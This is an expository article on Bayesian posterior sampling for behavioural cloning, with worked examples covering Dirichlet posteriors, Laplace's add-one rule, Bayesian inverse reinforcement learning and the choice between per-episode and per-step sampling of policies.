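# Posterior sampling for behavioural cloning

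## Behavioural cloning and the uncertainty it leaves out

Behavioural cloning trains a robot or a computer program by example. A person performs a task several times, a computer records what the person did in each situation, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces the recorded choices. *DF-ExpEnse* (2026), a paper on improving robot controllers after cloning, cites work on the method from as early as 1988, by Pomerleau, and from 1995, by Bain and Sammut. Ordinary cloning returns only the rule that fits the recordings best. Posterior sampling, which comes from Bayesian statistics, keeps many candidate rules, gives each a probability based on the recordings, and acts on one drawn at random or on the average of them all. The two approaches differ more in situations with few recordings than in those with many, where they nearly agree.

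### States, actions and policies

In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) recorded ten demonstrations of a real robot arm picking up an ear of corn and setting it in a pot, with a person steering the arm remotely. The *state* s is the situation at one moment, here roughly what a camera shows of the arm and the table. The *action* a is the arm's next small movement. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and the *horizon* H is the number of steps in it. A *reward* is a score given at each step, here 0 until the corn is in the pot and then 1. The usual measure of a policy is its average total reward per episode.

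The person at the controls is the *demonstrator*. The demonstrator also has a policy, in the sense that some movements are more likely than others in a given state, but nobody can observe it directly. The learner has only T demonstrations (T = 10 for the corn), each a list of states and the actions that followed. The recordings contain no rewards, so they don't indicate which movements were clumsy. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore allow the demonstrator to be random and imperfect.

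### Fitting the recorded actions

Cloning turns this into supervised learning, the same kind of problem as teaching a program to label photographs. The state is the input and the recorded action is the correct answer. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the objective from one question: if the learner had been at the controls, how probable were the recorded actions? For a policy with adjustable numbers θ, that probability is a product with one factor π(a | s) for each recorded pair. Logarithms turn the product into a sum without moving its maximum, so cloning looks for

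$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where D is the set of all recorded pairs. This is maximum-likelihood cloning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a loss to minimise. When actions are continuous, as arm movements are, a common shortcut has the network output a single movement and penalises its squared distance from the recorded one. That amounts to maximum likelihood for a bell curve of fixed width.

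With a short list of possible states and actions, the answer needs no neural network. Write n(s) for the number of times the demonstrations visit state s, and n(s,a) for the number of times the demonstrator took action a there. Collecting equal terms, the sum becomes

$$\sum_s\sum_a n(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

and each state becomes a separate problem, with the one constraint that its probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the ratio n(s,a)/π(a | s) must be the same for every action the demonstrator took in that state; otherwise, shifting a little probability from one action to another would raise the sum. So π(a | s) is proportional to n(s,a), and the constraint fixes the scale:

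$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}.$$

The best-fitting policy copies the observed frequencies. (Wagenmaker and colleagues keep separate counts for each step of the episode, but this doesn't affect the argument here.) A state with n(s) = 0 contributes no term to the sum, so any choice of action probabilities there fits the data equally well. Wagenmaker and colleagues give all actions equal probability in such states by convention, while a neural network extrapolates from states that look similar.

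Suppose that in one of the ten demonstrations the corn rolled against the side of the pot, and the person nudged it clear before picking it up. For that state n(s) = 1, so the fitted probability of nudging is 1 and the fitted probability of lifting the corn straight up is 0. These probabilities would be the same if all ten demonstrations had passed through the state with a nudge every time, although the evidence would be much stronger. If the demonstrator lifts with probability p, then n visits contain no lift with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.2 that is 0.8 after one visit, about 0.11 after ten, and about two in ten billion after a hundred. So a zero after a hundred visits is good evidence that the demonstrator hardly ever lifts, but after one visit it is barely evidence at all. Dividing by n(s) removes this information, so the fitted probabilities don't show whether the demonstrator never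 lifts or we just haven't seen it yet.

Rare states matter out of proportion to their share of the recordings, because a cloned policy tends to end up in them. Santana describes how a small error takes the learner somewhere the demonstrator seldom went, where its next action is less reliable, and the errors compound.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone watching the recordings could be unsure of the demonstrator's next move for two reasons. The first is that the demonstrator may vary. Some people approach the corn from the left on one attempt and from the right on the next, and even a thousand recordings would not predict which side they will choose next. This is *demonstrator randomness*, a form of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is that there may be too few recordings to show what the demonstrator does. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, and more recordings can reduce it. *Post-hoc Epistemic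 Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for robots. It treats uncertainty about which actions the demonstrations imply in a situation as epistemic, and uncertainty that arises because there are several valid ways to do the task as aleatoric.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the learner can observe. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey, makes the general point that one kind may turn into the other when the setting changes. If the person goes left or right depending on something outside the camera's view, the choice looks random. If a second camera shows what the first one misses, the learner could learn to predict the choice from more demonstrations.

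More demonstrations also do not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample with two situations. All the training data come from the first, and a hidden coin flip decides the right answer in the second. Uncertainty about the second situation stays at exactly one bit however much data comes from the first, but a single observation of the second removes it. If a small fraction of the data does come from the second situation, the amount of data needed grows as one over that fraction. This is common in behavioural cloning. If a skilled demonstrator never drops the corn behind the pot, no number of their demonstrations will show how to get it back out. A demonstration that starts with the corn behind the pot would help.

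### Bayes' rule for policies

Bayesian statistics keeps the information that the division discards. It begins with a *prior*, a probability p(π) for each candidate demonstrator policy before anyone looks at the recordings. It then multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability that this candidate would have produced the recorded actions, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p(\pi\mid D)=\frac{p(\pi)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{\pi'}p(\pi')\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\pi'(a\mid s)}.$$

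The result is the *posterior* over policies. With a continuous range of candidates, an integral replaces the sum. The physics of the corn and the table cancels out because it is the same whichever policy the demonstrator follows.

*Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2019) applied this rule to six strategy games on a grid. The candidates were small logical programs, the prior favoured short ones, and the algorithm kept a weighted mixture of 25. Five or fewer demonstrations were enough to learn policies that generalised perfectly in all six games. The full posterior brought only modest gains over the single most probable program, so much of this success came from the choice of candidates and prior.

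A posterior is a distribution over policies, but a robot needs one policy to follow. There are three obvious ways to get one. The *peak* is the most probable policy. The *posterior mean policy* averages the candidates' action probabilities, weighted by posterior probability. A *posterior sample* is one complete policy drawn at random in proportion to its posterior probability.

Go back to the corn against the pot, and allow only three candidates: a demonstrator who always nudges, one who nudges or lifts with equal chance, and one who always lifts. Give each a prior of 1/3. One recorded nudge has probability 1, 1/2 and 0 under the three candidates, so the posterior is 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Ten recorded nudges leave the mixed candidate with a probability of only 1/1025. The probability of lifting then depends on what one takes from the posterior:

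| Taken from the posterior | Probability of lifting after one nudge | Probability of lifting after ten nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior mean policy | 1/6 | 1/2050 |
| Posterior sample | 1/2 if the draw is the mixed candidate (chance 1/3), otherwise 0 | 1/2 if the draw is the mixed candidate (chance 1/1025), otherwise 0 |

The peak of the posterior behaves just like the cloned policy because, as Wagenmaker and colleagues point out, under a uniform prior over all policies the peak is exactly n(s,a)/n(s), which is the cloned policy. Ordinary cloning is therefore already Bayesian in a sense, but it keeps only the peak of the posterior and discards its width.

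The average keeps some of that width but blends the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one posterior is certain that the demonstrator goes left half the time. Suppose another is split evenly between a demonstrator who always goes left and one who always goes right. The posterior mean policy is half left, half right in both cases. To tell them apart one has to look at the candidates separately. The standard decomposition does this with entropy, a measure of spread that is zero for a sure thing and one bit for a fair coin:

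entropy of the average policy = average entropy of the candidates + disagreement among the candidates.

The left side is one bit in both cases. In the first, the whole bit comes from the demonstrator's randomness. In the second, each candidate is perfectly predictable, so the whole bit is epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between the candidates, and one more recording would eliminate it.

### Diffusion policies and finetuning

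Arm movements do not come in a short list, and the robot experiments in this field mostly use a *diffusion policy* to represent them. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, introduced the method for robots that act on camera images. To train it, one takes a recorded action, adds random noise of a known size, and has a network predict the noise from the noisy action, the state and the noise level. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and repeats a correction step,

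$$a^{k-1}=b\,\bigl(a^{k}-c\,\varepsilon_\theta(s,a^{k},k)+z\bigr),$$

where ε_θ is the network's noise prediction, z is a little fresh noise, and a preset schedule supplies b and c. The index k counts down to 0, at which point a⁰ is the action to execute. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, which is the attraction. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, it can go around the block on the left or on the right. A network trained on squared distance alone would head for the middle, into the block, whereas a diffusion policy picks a side. Its randomness imitates variety in the recordings, however. The training loss approximates maximum likelihood, so nothing in it asks for wider behaviour where recordings are few.

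Cloning is often followed by reinforcement learning (RL), a sequence that *TMRL* (2026) describes as standard practice in robot learning. In *RL finetuning*, the cloned policy attempts the task, and an algorithm uses the rewards to make successful behaviour more likely. For the corn task, Wagenmaker and colleagues ran each cloned policy 100 times, marked each attempt a success or a failure, and reset the scene by hand afterwards. From these labels they trained a value function, which estimates how well the task will go after a given action in a given state. At each step, the robot then samples several actions from the cloned policy and takes the one with the highest estimate, a procedure called Best-of-N. This procedure can only choose among the actions it samples. If lifting the corn is the better move but the cloned policy gives it probability zero, no attempt includes a lift, so the rewards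 provide no evidence of its value and Best-of-N cannot select it.

A policy's average success rate is a poor guide to whether it can sometimes succeed from every starting position. A policy that succeeds half the time from every position scores 50%, and so does one that always succeeds from half of the positions and never from the rest, but only the first produces successes to learn from at every position. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) measured the difference by running a policy k times from the same start and checking whether at least one run succeeded. During cloning, success within many tries peaked early and then fell, even while single-try success was still rising. They then compared an earlier and a final snapshot of the same training run, which had similar single-try success, though the earlier one had more success within many tries. On a simulated threading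 task, a policy retrained on the earlier snapshot's successful attempts succeeded 37% of the time, against 32% for one retrained on the final snapshot's. The earlier snapshot also did better after RL finetuning with an equal budget. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of succeeding from more positions, since the final snapshot had also overfitted the demonstrations more. The measure also does not reliably rank snapshots whose single-try success differs a lot, because the better starting point can then depend on the task and the amount of finetuning available.

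Imitation learning can use epistemic uncertainty in two ways. One is to vary the policy's actions more where it is uncertain, so that finetuning has a wider range of behaviour to learn from. Wagenmaker and colleagues' method, PostBC, does this by adding noise to the recorded actions before training, with more noise where the demonstrations leave more doubt. The other is to act less and ask for help where the policy is uncertain. Keller and colleagues use uncertainty to decide when a robot should request help or new demonstrations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate policy gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Varying the actions makes sense when a person can reset a failed attempt in a few seconds, but uncertainty is a reason to ask first when a failure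 could do real damage.

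## Computing the posterior over the demonstrator's policy

The corn example allowed only three candidate demonstrators. A real demonstrator could have any action probabilities, so the range of candidates is continuous. When there are only a few states and actions, the posterior over this range still has an exact formula, and computing it takes little more than counting.

### From counts to a posterior

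Take a single state with A possible actions, and let p₁, …, p_A be the demonstrator's unknown action probabilities there. None is negative, and they add up to 1. While the state stays fixed, shorten n(s,a) to n_a and n(s) to n. A uniform prior gives every possible list of probabilities the same density, so the posterior density is proportional to the probability of the recorded actions:

$$f(p_1,\dots,p_A\mid D)\;\propto\;\prod_{a=1}^{A}p_a^{\,n_a}.$$

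A *Dirichlet distribution* with parameters c₁, …, c_A has a density proportional to the product of p_a^(c_a − 1) over all actions a. The uniform prior is Dirichlet(1, …, 1), since every exponent is zero, and the posterior is Dirichlet(n₁ + 1, …, n_A + 1). Each recorded action adds 1 to its own parameter.

The log posterior density is, up to a constant, the sum of n_a log p_a over actions a. Behavioural cloning maximises the same sum, so the posterior peaks at the cloned policy, p_a = n_a/n.

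The mean takes one more step. The integral of a Dirichlet product over all possible lists has a standard value,

$$\int\prod_a p_a^{\,c_a-1}\,dp=\frac{\Gamma(c_1)\cdots\Gamma(c_A)}{\Gamma(C)},\qquad C=c_1+\dots+c_A,$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which satisfies Γ(c + 1) = cΓ(c). Multiplying the product by p_a raises c_a by 1, so the mean of p_a is a ratio of two such integrals. Almost everything cancels:

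$$\mathbb{E}[p_a]=\frac{\Gamma(c_a+1)\,\Gamma(C)}{\Gamma(c_a)\,\Gamma(C+1)}=\frac{c_a}{C}.$$

With the posterior's parameters put in, the posterior mean policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}.$$

This is Laplace's add-one rule, also known as add-one smoothing. It adds one to the recorded count of every action, then divides each count by the new total, as cloning does with the original counts. In a state with no visits, it gives every action probability 1/A. Laplace's eighteenth-century version had two outcomes and gave (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n trials.

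For an action with no recordings, the posterior peaks at zero, but its mean is above zero. A probability cannot be negative, so the remaining weight all lies above the peak and raises the mean.

Extending the posterior to a whole policy requires no new mathematics, because the uniform prior and the probability of the recordings both factor by state. The posterior is therefore a product of independent Dirichlet distributions, one per state. To sample a complete policy, a program draws a list of action probabilities for each state from that state's distribution.

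### Eight visits and eight hundred

Suppose a state has four actions. In eight visits the demonstrator took the first action seven times, the second once and the other two never. The posterior is Dirichlet(8, 2, 1, 1), whose parameters add up to 12. The table compares its mean with the cloned policy, first for these counts and then for a hundred times the data in the same proportions.

| Policy | First action | Second action | Third action | Fourth action |
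|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 8 or 800 visits | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior mean, 8 visits | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Posterior mean, 800 visits | 0.872 | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The convergence is easier to see if the add-one rule is written as a weighted average:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s)}{n(s)+A}\cdot\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}+\frac{A}{n(s)+A}\cdot\frac1A.$$

The cloned policy has two thirds of the weight after eight visits and 99.5% after eight hundred. The uniformly random policy has the rest.

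The average does not show how much the candidate policies differ. Under a Dirichlet distribution, the probability of any one action follows a Beta distribution, which for the third action after eight visits is Beta(1, 11). Its mean is 1/12, or 0.083, and its standard deviation is nearly as large, at about 0.077. The chance that the true probability exceeds x is (1 − x)¹¹, so the 95th percentile is about 0.24. The demonstrator takes the third action more than 10% of the time in about three in ten posterior samples, and less than 1% of the time in about one in ten. After eight hundred visits the 95th percentile is 0.0037, and in almost every sample the demonstrator takes the action too rarely to notice.

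### What the prior decides

A uniform prior sounds neutral, but after eight visits it supplies a third of the answer. A more general choice is Dirichlet(α, …, α), which replaces the added 1 by α:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+\alpha}{n(s)+A\alpha}.$$

In the example, with the same recordings, the probability of each unseen action falls from 0.083 at α = 1 to 0.05 at α = 0.5 and about 0.012 at α = 0.1. A value below 1 expresses a belief that demonstrators mostly stick to a few actions in any given state. As α approaches zero, the prior allows for almost no variety, and the posterior mean approaches the cloned policy.

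The number of possible actions also affects the posterior. If we keep the counts at 7 and 1 but divide the possible movements more finely, into a hundred actions, the add-one rule gives the first action a probability of 8/108, or about 7%, though the demonstrator chose it seven times in eight. The 98 unseen actions together get 91%. For a robot arm controlled by seven numbers, ten settings for each would make ten million actions, and ten demonstrations would barely move the posterior mean away from uniform. Arm movements therefore need a different model, usually a bell curve around an unknown average movement.

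Wagenmaker and colleagues strengthen the prior to make the bounds in their proofs hold. They spread a total of λ pretend observations evenly over the actions, where λ is the larger of A and 4 log(HT). With four actions, ten demonstrations and a hundred steps in each, λ is about 27.6, and an unseen action in the example would get probability 0.19. This prior is hard to read as a belief about demonstrators, since λ grows with the number of demonstrations. Their final policy mixes the resulting average into the cloned policy with only a small weight.

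α can be estimated from the recordings, though one state isn't enough to do so with any confidence. Averaged over the prior, the eight recorded actions have probability 0.0008 if α = 1, 0.0015 if α = 0.5 and 0.0018 if α = 0.1. But if twenty states each had seven recordings of one action, one of another and none of the other two, the recordings would be about 25 million times as probable with α = 0.1 as with α = 1. Estimating α from many states at once takes little computation and improves on picking it by hand.

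Estimating α shows how concentrated the demonstrator's choices tend to be, but it still leaves out most of what a person would infer from the recordings. The third and fourth actions in the example remain exactly tied, even if the third is a slight variation on the first and the fourth would knock over the pot. In a state without recordings, every action still has probability 1/A, even if the state differs by only a millimetre from a well-recorded one. A better prior has to relate states to one another and actions to one another. The small logical programs that Silver and colleagues used as candidates do this, because a single program specifies what to do in every state.

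### Inferring what the demonstrator wants

A more common way to connect states is to assume that the demonstrator is pursuing a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a prior on reward functions and used the demonstrations to update it.

The link from rewards to actions is the optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a): the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually discounted. Given a reward function R, the model assumes that the demonstrator chooses actions with probability

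$$\pi_R(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}}.$$

The number β sets how closely the demonstrator's choices follow the values of the actions. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. For finite β above 0, better actions are more likely, but mistakes remain possible.

Since each reward function yields one complete policy, a posterior over rewards is automatically a posterior over policies. To sample a policy, draw a reward function from the posterior and compute π_R. To get the posterior mean policy, average π_R over the posterior:

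$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\int \pi_R(a\mid s)\,p(R\mid D)\,dR.$$

This gives a prediction in every state, including those the demonstrator never visited.

A corridor of five squares shows the effect. The demonstrator wants to reach either the left end or the right end, with equal prior probability, and each step reduces the reward by half a point. A step away from the goal adds two steps to the route, so it is worth one point less than a step towards it. With β = 2, the demonstrator steps towards the goal with probability 0.88. If the only recording is a single step to the right from the middle square, the probability that the goal is on the right rises from 0.5 to 0.88. In the square to the left of the middle, which has no recordings, the posterior mean policy then goes right with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79. The add-one rule would give 0.5 there. More recordings of steps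 to the right would raise the figure towards 0.88 but no higher, because the demonstrator still steps away from the goal at random with probability 0.12.

This generalisation depends on assumptions that the tabular posterior doesn't need. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and does not change policy over time. The transition probabilities still cancel out of Bayes' rule, but computing Q* requires knowing or sampling where each action leads. If the demonstrator in the corridor wanted to stop one square short of the right end, neither candidate would be correct, but the posterior would still come to assign nearly all its probability to one of them.

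A compromise is to let the reward set the prior in each state without dictating the policy. For a given reward function, one can use a Dirichlet prior with parameters κπ_R(a | s), where κ says how many recordings the reward model is worth. The posterior mean for that reward is then

$$\frac{n(s,a)+\kappa\,\pi_R(a\mid s)}{n(s)+\kappa}.$$

In the earlier example with counts 7, 1, 0 and 0, if the reward model predicts 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 and κ = 4, the two unseen actions get probabilities of 0.05 and 0.017 instead of 0.083 each. With many visits, the counts outweigh the reward model's predictions, even if the reward model is bad.

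The prior on rewards can also encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest bell-shaped or sharply peaked priors when most states should have negligible reward, and a prior with weight at both extremes when only a few goal states matter. For simulated adventure games, they used an Ising prior, which ties together the rewards of neighbouring states. With it, they recovered the true rewards significantly better than with uniform and Gaussian priors that treated states separately.

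Ramachandran and Amir also found a counterpart to the link between cloning and the posterior peak. If the prior is sharply peaked (Laplacian) and the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, the reward posterior peaks at the answer given by one of Ng and Russell's earlier, non-Bayesian algorithms. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, because one behaviour often has several explanations and the posterior over rewards usually has several peaks. This matters less for imitation, since rewards that imply the same policy make the same predictions.

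However, work in this field usually aims for a policy that does the task well, which is not quite the same as imitation. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the *average* reward has the lowest expected loss. That policy can outperform a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The average of π_R instead predicts what the demonstrator would do, mistakes included, and corresponds to the posterior mean in behavioural cloning.

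### What the calculation costs

A posterior over rewards can't be computed by counting, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and computes the optimal policy for it. It then proposes a small change to the reward of one state and checks whether the old policy is still optimal. If it isn't, a few steps of planning are usually enough to update it. The algorithm accepts the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new reward function's posterior probability to the old one's, and repeats. The normalising constant cancels in this ratio, so the algorithm never has to compute it.

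For N states and a uniform prior, they prove that the number of steps needed grows roughly as N². The proof requires the largest reward to shrink as 1/N, which they call harmless because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards. But with β fixed, smaller rewards also shrink the differences in value, so the assumed demonstrator becomes more random as N grows. The result therefore gives little information about large problems with a skilled demonstrator.

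Later methods mostly avoid the repeated planning. Going from rewards to Q-values means solving the whole task, whereas the reverse takes one line:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Bigr],$$

where γ is the discount and s′ is the next state. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, a sampler that works mainly with Q-values and converts them to rewards.

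Sampling is still slow. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) recomputed the posterior after each new demonstration. One update took about five seconds on a single processor thread for a small grid with three unknown rewards, and about five minutes for a 10 × 10 grid with a separate unknown reward in each square. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so sampling rewards state by state is infeasible for most robots.

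The main alternative is *variational inference*, which picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until it is close to the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) introduces QVIRL, which uses a neural network to output a mean and a standard deviation for every Q-value. The network also outputs a list of numbers describing each state and action. Q-values with similar descriptions are correlated, so a demonstration in one state changes predictions in others. Training raises the probability of the recorded actions and penalises reward distributions far from the prior. QVIRL took about 20,000 training steps per run, and it is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels.

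### Whether the uncertainty is right

A fast approximation is of little use here if its uncertainty estimates are wrong. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on a hundred random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. They compared it with ValueWalk, which can sample from the true posterior, and with AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's 2021 variational method. Accurate 90% intervals should contain the truth about 90% of the time. The last column gives the share of probability that must move to turn each method's posterior mean policy into ValueWalk's.

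| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probability inside 90% interval | Distance from ValueWalk's average policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | 0.21 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | 0.25 |

AVRIL is badly overconfident. It keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, so its reward posterior leaves out most of the uncertainty about the policy. It is also sensitive to a setting that ties rewards to Q-values. On a 3 × 3 grid, raising this setting from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the uncertainty to almost nothing in eight of the nine states, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. AVRIL's uncertainty estimates had already been rejected in the 2025 experiments as unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request.

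QVIRL's intervals are about right, but its posterior mean policy is not much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's is, and still misplaces about a fifth of the probability. That error matters more than the intervals to anyone who wants to act on the mean policy. The test also favoured the methods, because the simulated demonstrators chose their actions by the formula the methods assume, and the methods were given the correct β.

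Nobody knows β for human demonstrators, and Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with the wrong value. With few demonstrations, it did best with β set for a more random demonstrator than the real one. In general, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. This makes sense because overestimating β means treating every recorded action, including slips, as strong evidence of what the demonstrator wants.

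On two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations each, QVIRL scored somewhat higher than behavioural cloning: 19.7 against 19.1 in Pong, and 701 against 597 in Space Invaders. It was much better at predicting held-out demonstrator actions. Their log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) was −2.1 under QVIRL and −14.8 under cloning in Pong, and −5.2 against −18.7 in Space Invaders. Cloning played Pong nearly as well as QVIRL even though it gave some of the demonstrator's actions almost no probability.

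QVIRL does not carry over directly to the robot arm and the corn, because its formula for the demonstrator's choices sums over a finite list of actions. Every task in these tests had such a list. Behavioural cloning needs only the recordings, but Bajgar and colleagues recommend also training QVIRL on extra experience from the environment, such as the learner's own attempts, because demonstrations alone leave the posterior untrained in places the demonstrator never went.

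## Keeping one sampled policy for an episode, or drawing again at every step

A program that acts on posterior samples can draw one complete policy at the start of an episode and follow it to the end, or draw a new policy at every step. Both methods give the first action the same probabilities, but they can differ in how later actions depend on earlier ones.

### Two ways to act on one posterior

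Drawing a new policy at every step is equivalent to following the posterior mean policy. The program draws candidate π with probability p(π | D), and that candidate takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Summing the product of these probabilities over all candidates gives the posterior mean policy's probability of taking action a. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones.

For the states s₁, …, s_H and actions a₁, …, a_H of one episode, the probabilities of the actions under the two methods are

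$$\text{fresh draws: }\prod_{t=1}^{H}\int\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(\pi\mid D)\,d\pi,\qquad \text{kept draw: }\int\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(\pi\mid D)\,d\pi.$$

Fresh draws give a product of averages, and a kept draw gives an average of products.

The state from the previous section, with counts 7, 1, 0 and 0, has posterior Dirichlet(8, 2, 1, 1). If an episode passes through it twice and the policy is drawn afresh each time, the chance of the same action both times is the sum of the squared posterior means, (64 + 4 + 1 + 1)/144, or 0.486. If one draw is kept for the episode, the chance is the posterior mean of the sum of p_a². For a Dirichlet with parameters c_a that add up to C, this is the sum of c_a(c_a + 1) divided by C(C + 1), which here is 82/156, or 0.526.

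| In the state with counts 7, 1, 0, 0 | Fresh draws | One kept draw |
|---|---|---|
| Same action on two visits | 0.486 | 0.526 |
| Third action again, after taking it once | 1/12 | 2/13 |
| Third action at least once in ten visits | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Average number of third actions in ten visits | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both methods try the third action equally often on average, but a kept draw concentrates the attempts in fewer episodes.

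The gap between 0.526 and 0.486 equals the sum of the posterior variances of the four probabilities, so it comes entirely from epistemic uncertainty. The gap falls to 0.0003 after eight hundred visits in the same proportions. Keeping one sampled policy for the whole episode does not reduce the randomness learned from the demonstrator, because a policy that goes left half the time still chooses at random on every visit.

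### When the choice makes no difference

Because the tabular posterior treats states independently, keeping one draw for the whole episode differs from drawing again at every step only when a state recurs. In the theorems of Wagenmaker and colleagues, even a recurring state makes no difference. Their policy has a separate list of probabilities for each state at each step of the episode, with a uniform prior over all such policies. Each step happens once per episode, so no episode uses the same list twice. The integral of the product then splits into a product of integrals, and the two methods produce trajectories with the same distribution. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer one method over the other within an episode.

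The two methods differ again with a neural network, because the same weights determine the actions in every state. A draw of weights that favours going left in one camera image will probably favour it in the next. Suppose the corridor from the previous section has 21 squares and the program starts in the middle, so that reaching an end in ten steps requires every step to go in the same direction. Suppose also that the posterior is evenly split between a demonstrator heading for the left end and one heading for the right. If the program draws one goal and keeps it, its chance of reaching an end in ten steps is about 0.28. If it draws a new goal at every step, each step is equally likely to go left or right, and the chance is about 0.002.

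### Thompson sampling and its descendants

Acting on a posterior sample goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The standard setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. *Thompson sampling* draws a set of payout rates from the posterior, plays the machine with the highest drawn rate, and updates the posterior with the result. Each play is a complete episode, so there are no later steps for which to keep the draw.

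The choice between keeping a sampled policy and drawing a new one arises in tasks with many steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces both options to earlier work. Strens (2000) proposed keeping a policy for an episode, or for roughly as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. Ortega and Braun (2010) proposed resampling at every step.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a guarantee for Strens's approach. At the start of each episode, their algorithm draws one complete environment, with its rewards and its transition probabilities. It computes the best policy for that environment and follows it to the end. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with the best policy for the true environment. After n steps, the expected regret is at most of order

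$$H\,S\sqrt{A\,n\log(SAn)},$$

so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof starts from a simple observation: given everything seen so far, the true environment and the sampled one have the same distribution.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) shows how badly resampling at every step can do. The agent starts in the middle of a chain, N steps from either end, and knows that exactly one end holds a reward. If it keeps its draw, it walks straight to one end and knows after one episode where the reward is. Resampling at every step makes it move at random, so it needs about 2^N episodes on average to get its first reward. This example is deliberately extreme. With a vaguer prior, resampling did less badly but still worse than keeping the draw, and the gap grew with the length of the chain.

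The same thing happens with neural networks. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) trained one network with several output heads, each estimating the value of every action. The heads disagree because their random initialisation and training data differ, and this disagreement stands in for a posterior. The agent picks a head at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the end. This agent kept learning as the chains of states it was tested on grew longer, while an otherwise identical agent that picked a new head at every step did not scale to long chains. Across 49 Atari games, the agent that followed one head per episode reached human performance about 30% faster on average than the standard algorithm, which explores by taking occasional random actions.

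The best interval between draws is not always one episode, and *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) treats it as a setting to tune. Drawing too rarely loses the benefit of random exploration, while drawing too often forces the network to learn features that suit many different output weights at once. For Atari, the paper used an interval on the order of an episode's length.

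### What changes without rewards

The observation behind Osband and colleagues' proof also applies to imitation. If the prior is right, then given the demonstrations, a posterior sample has the same distribution as the demonstrator's true policy. For any reward function, the expected score of a sampled policy therefore equals the demonstrator's expected score. This is a weak guarantee, because the expectation averages over every demonstrator that is plausible under the posterior. Under a uniform prior, many of these demonstrators act haphazardly wherever recordings are scarce, so a sampled policy can match their average score and still perform poorly.

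Imitation also lacks the feedback that makes Thompson sampling work. In a bandit, each payout is evidence about the machines, so the agent soon stops playing the bad ones. The posterior in imitation is about the demonstrator, and the robot's own attempts provide no evidence about what the demonstrator would do. If the robot draws a clumsy policy, follows it for an episode and drops the corn, it is just as likely to draw that policy again. Rewards affect the choice of behaviour only once RL finetuning begins, and they do so through a value function or a change to the policy, without updating the posterior.

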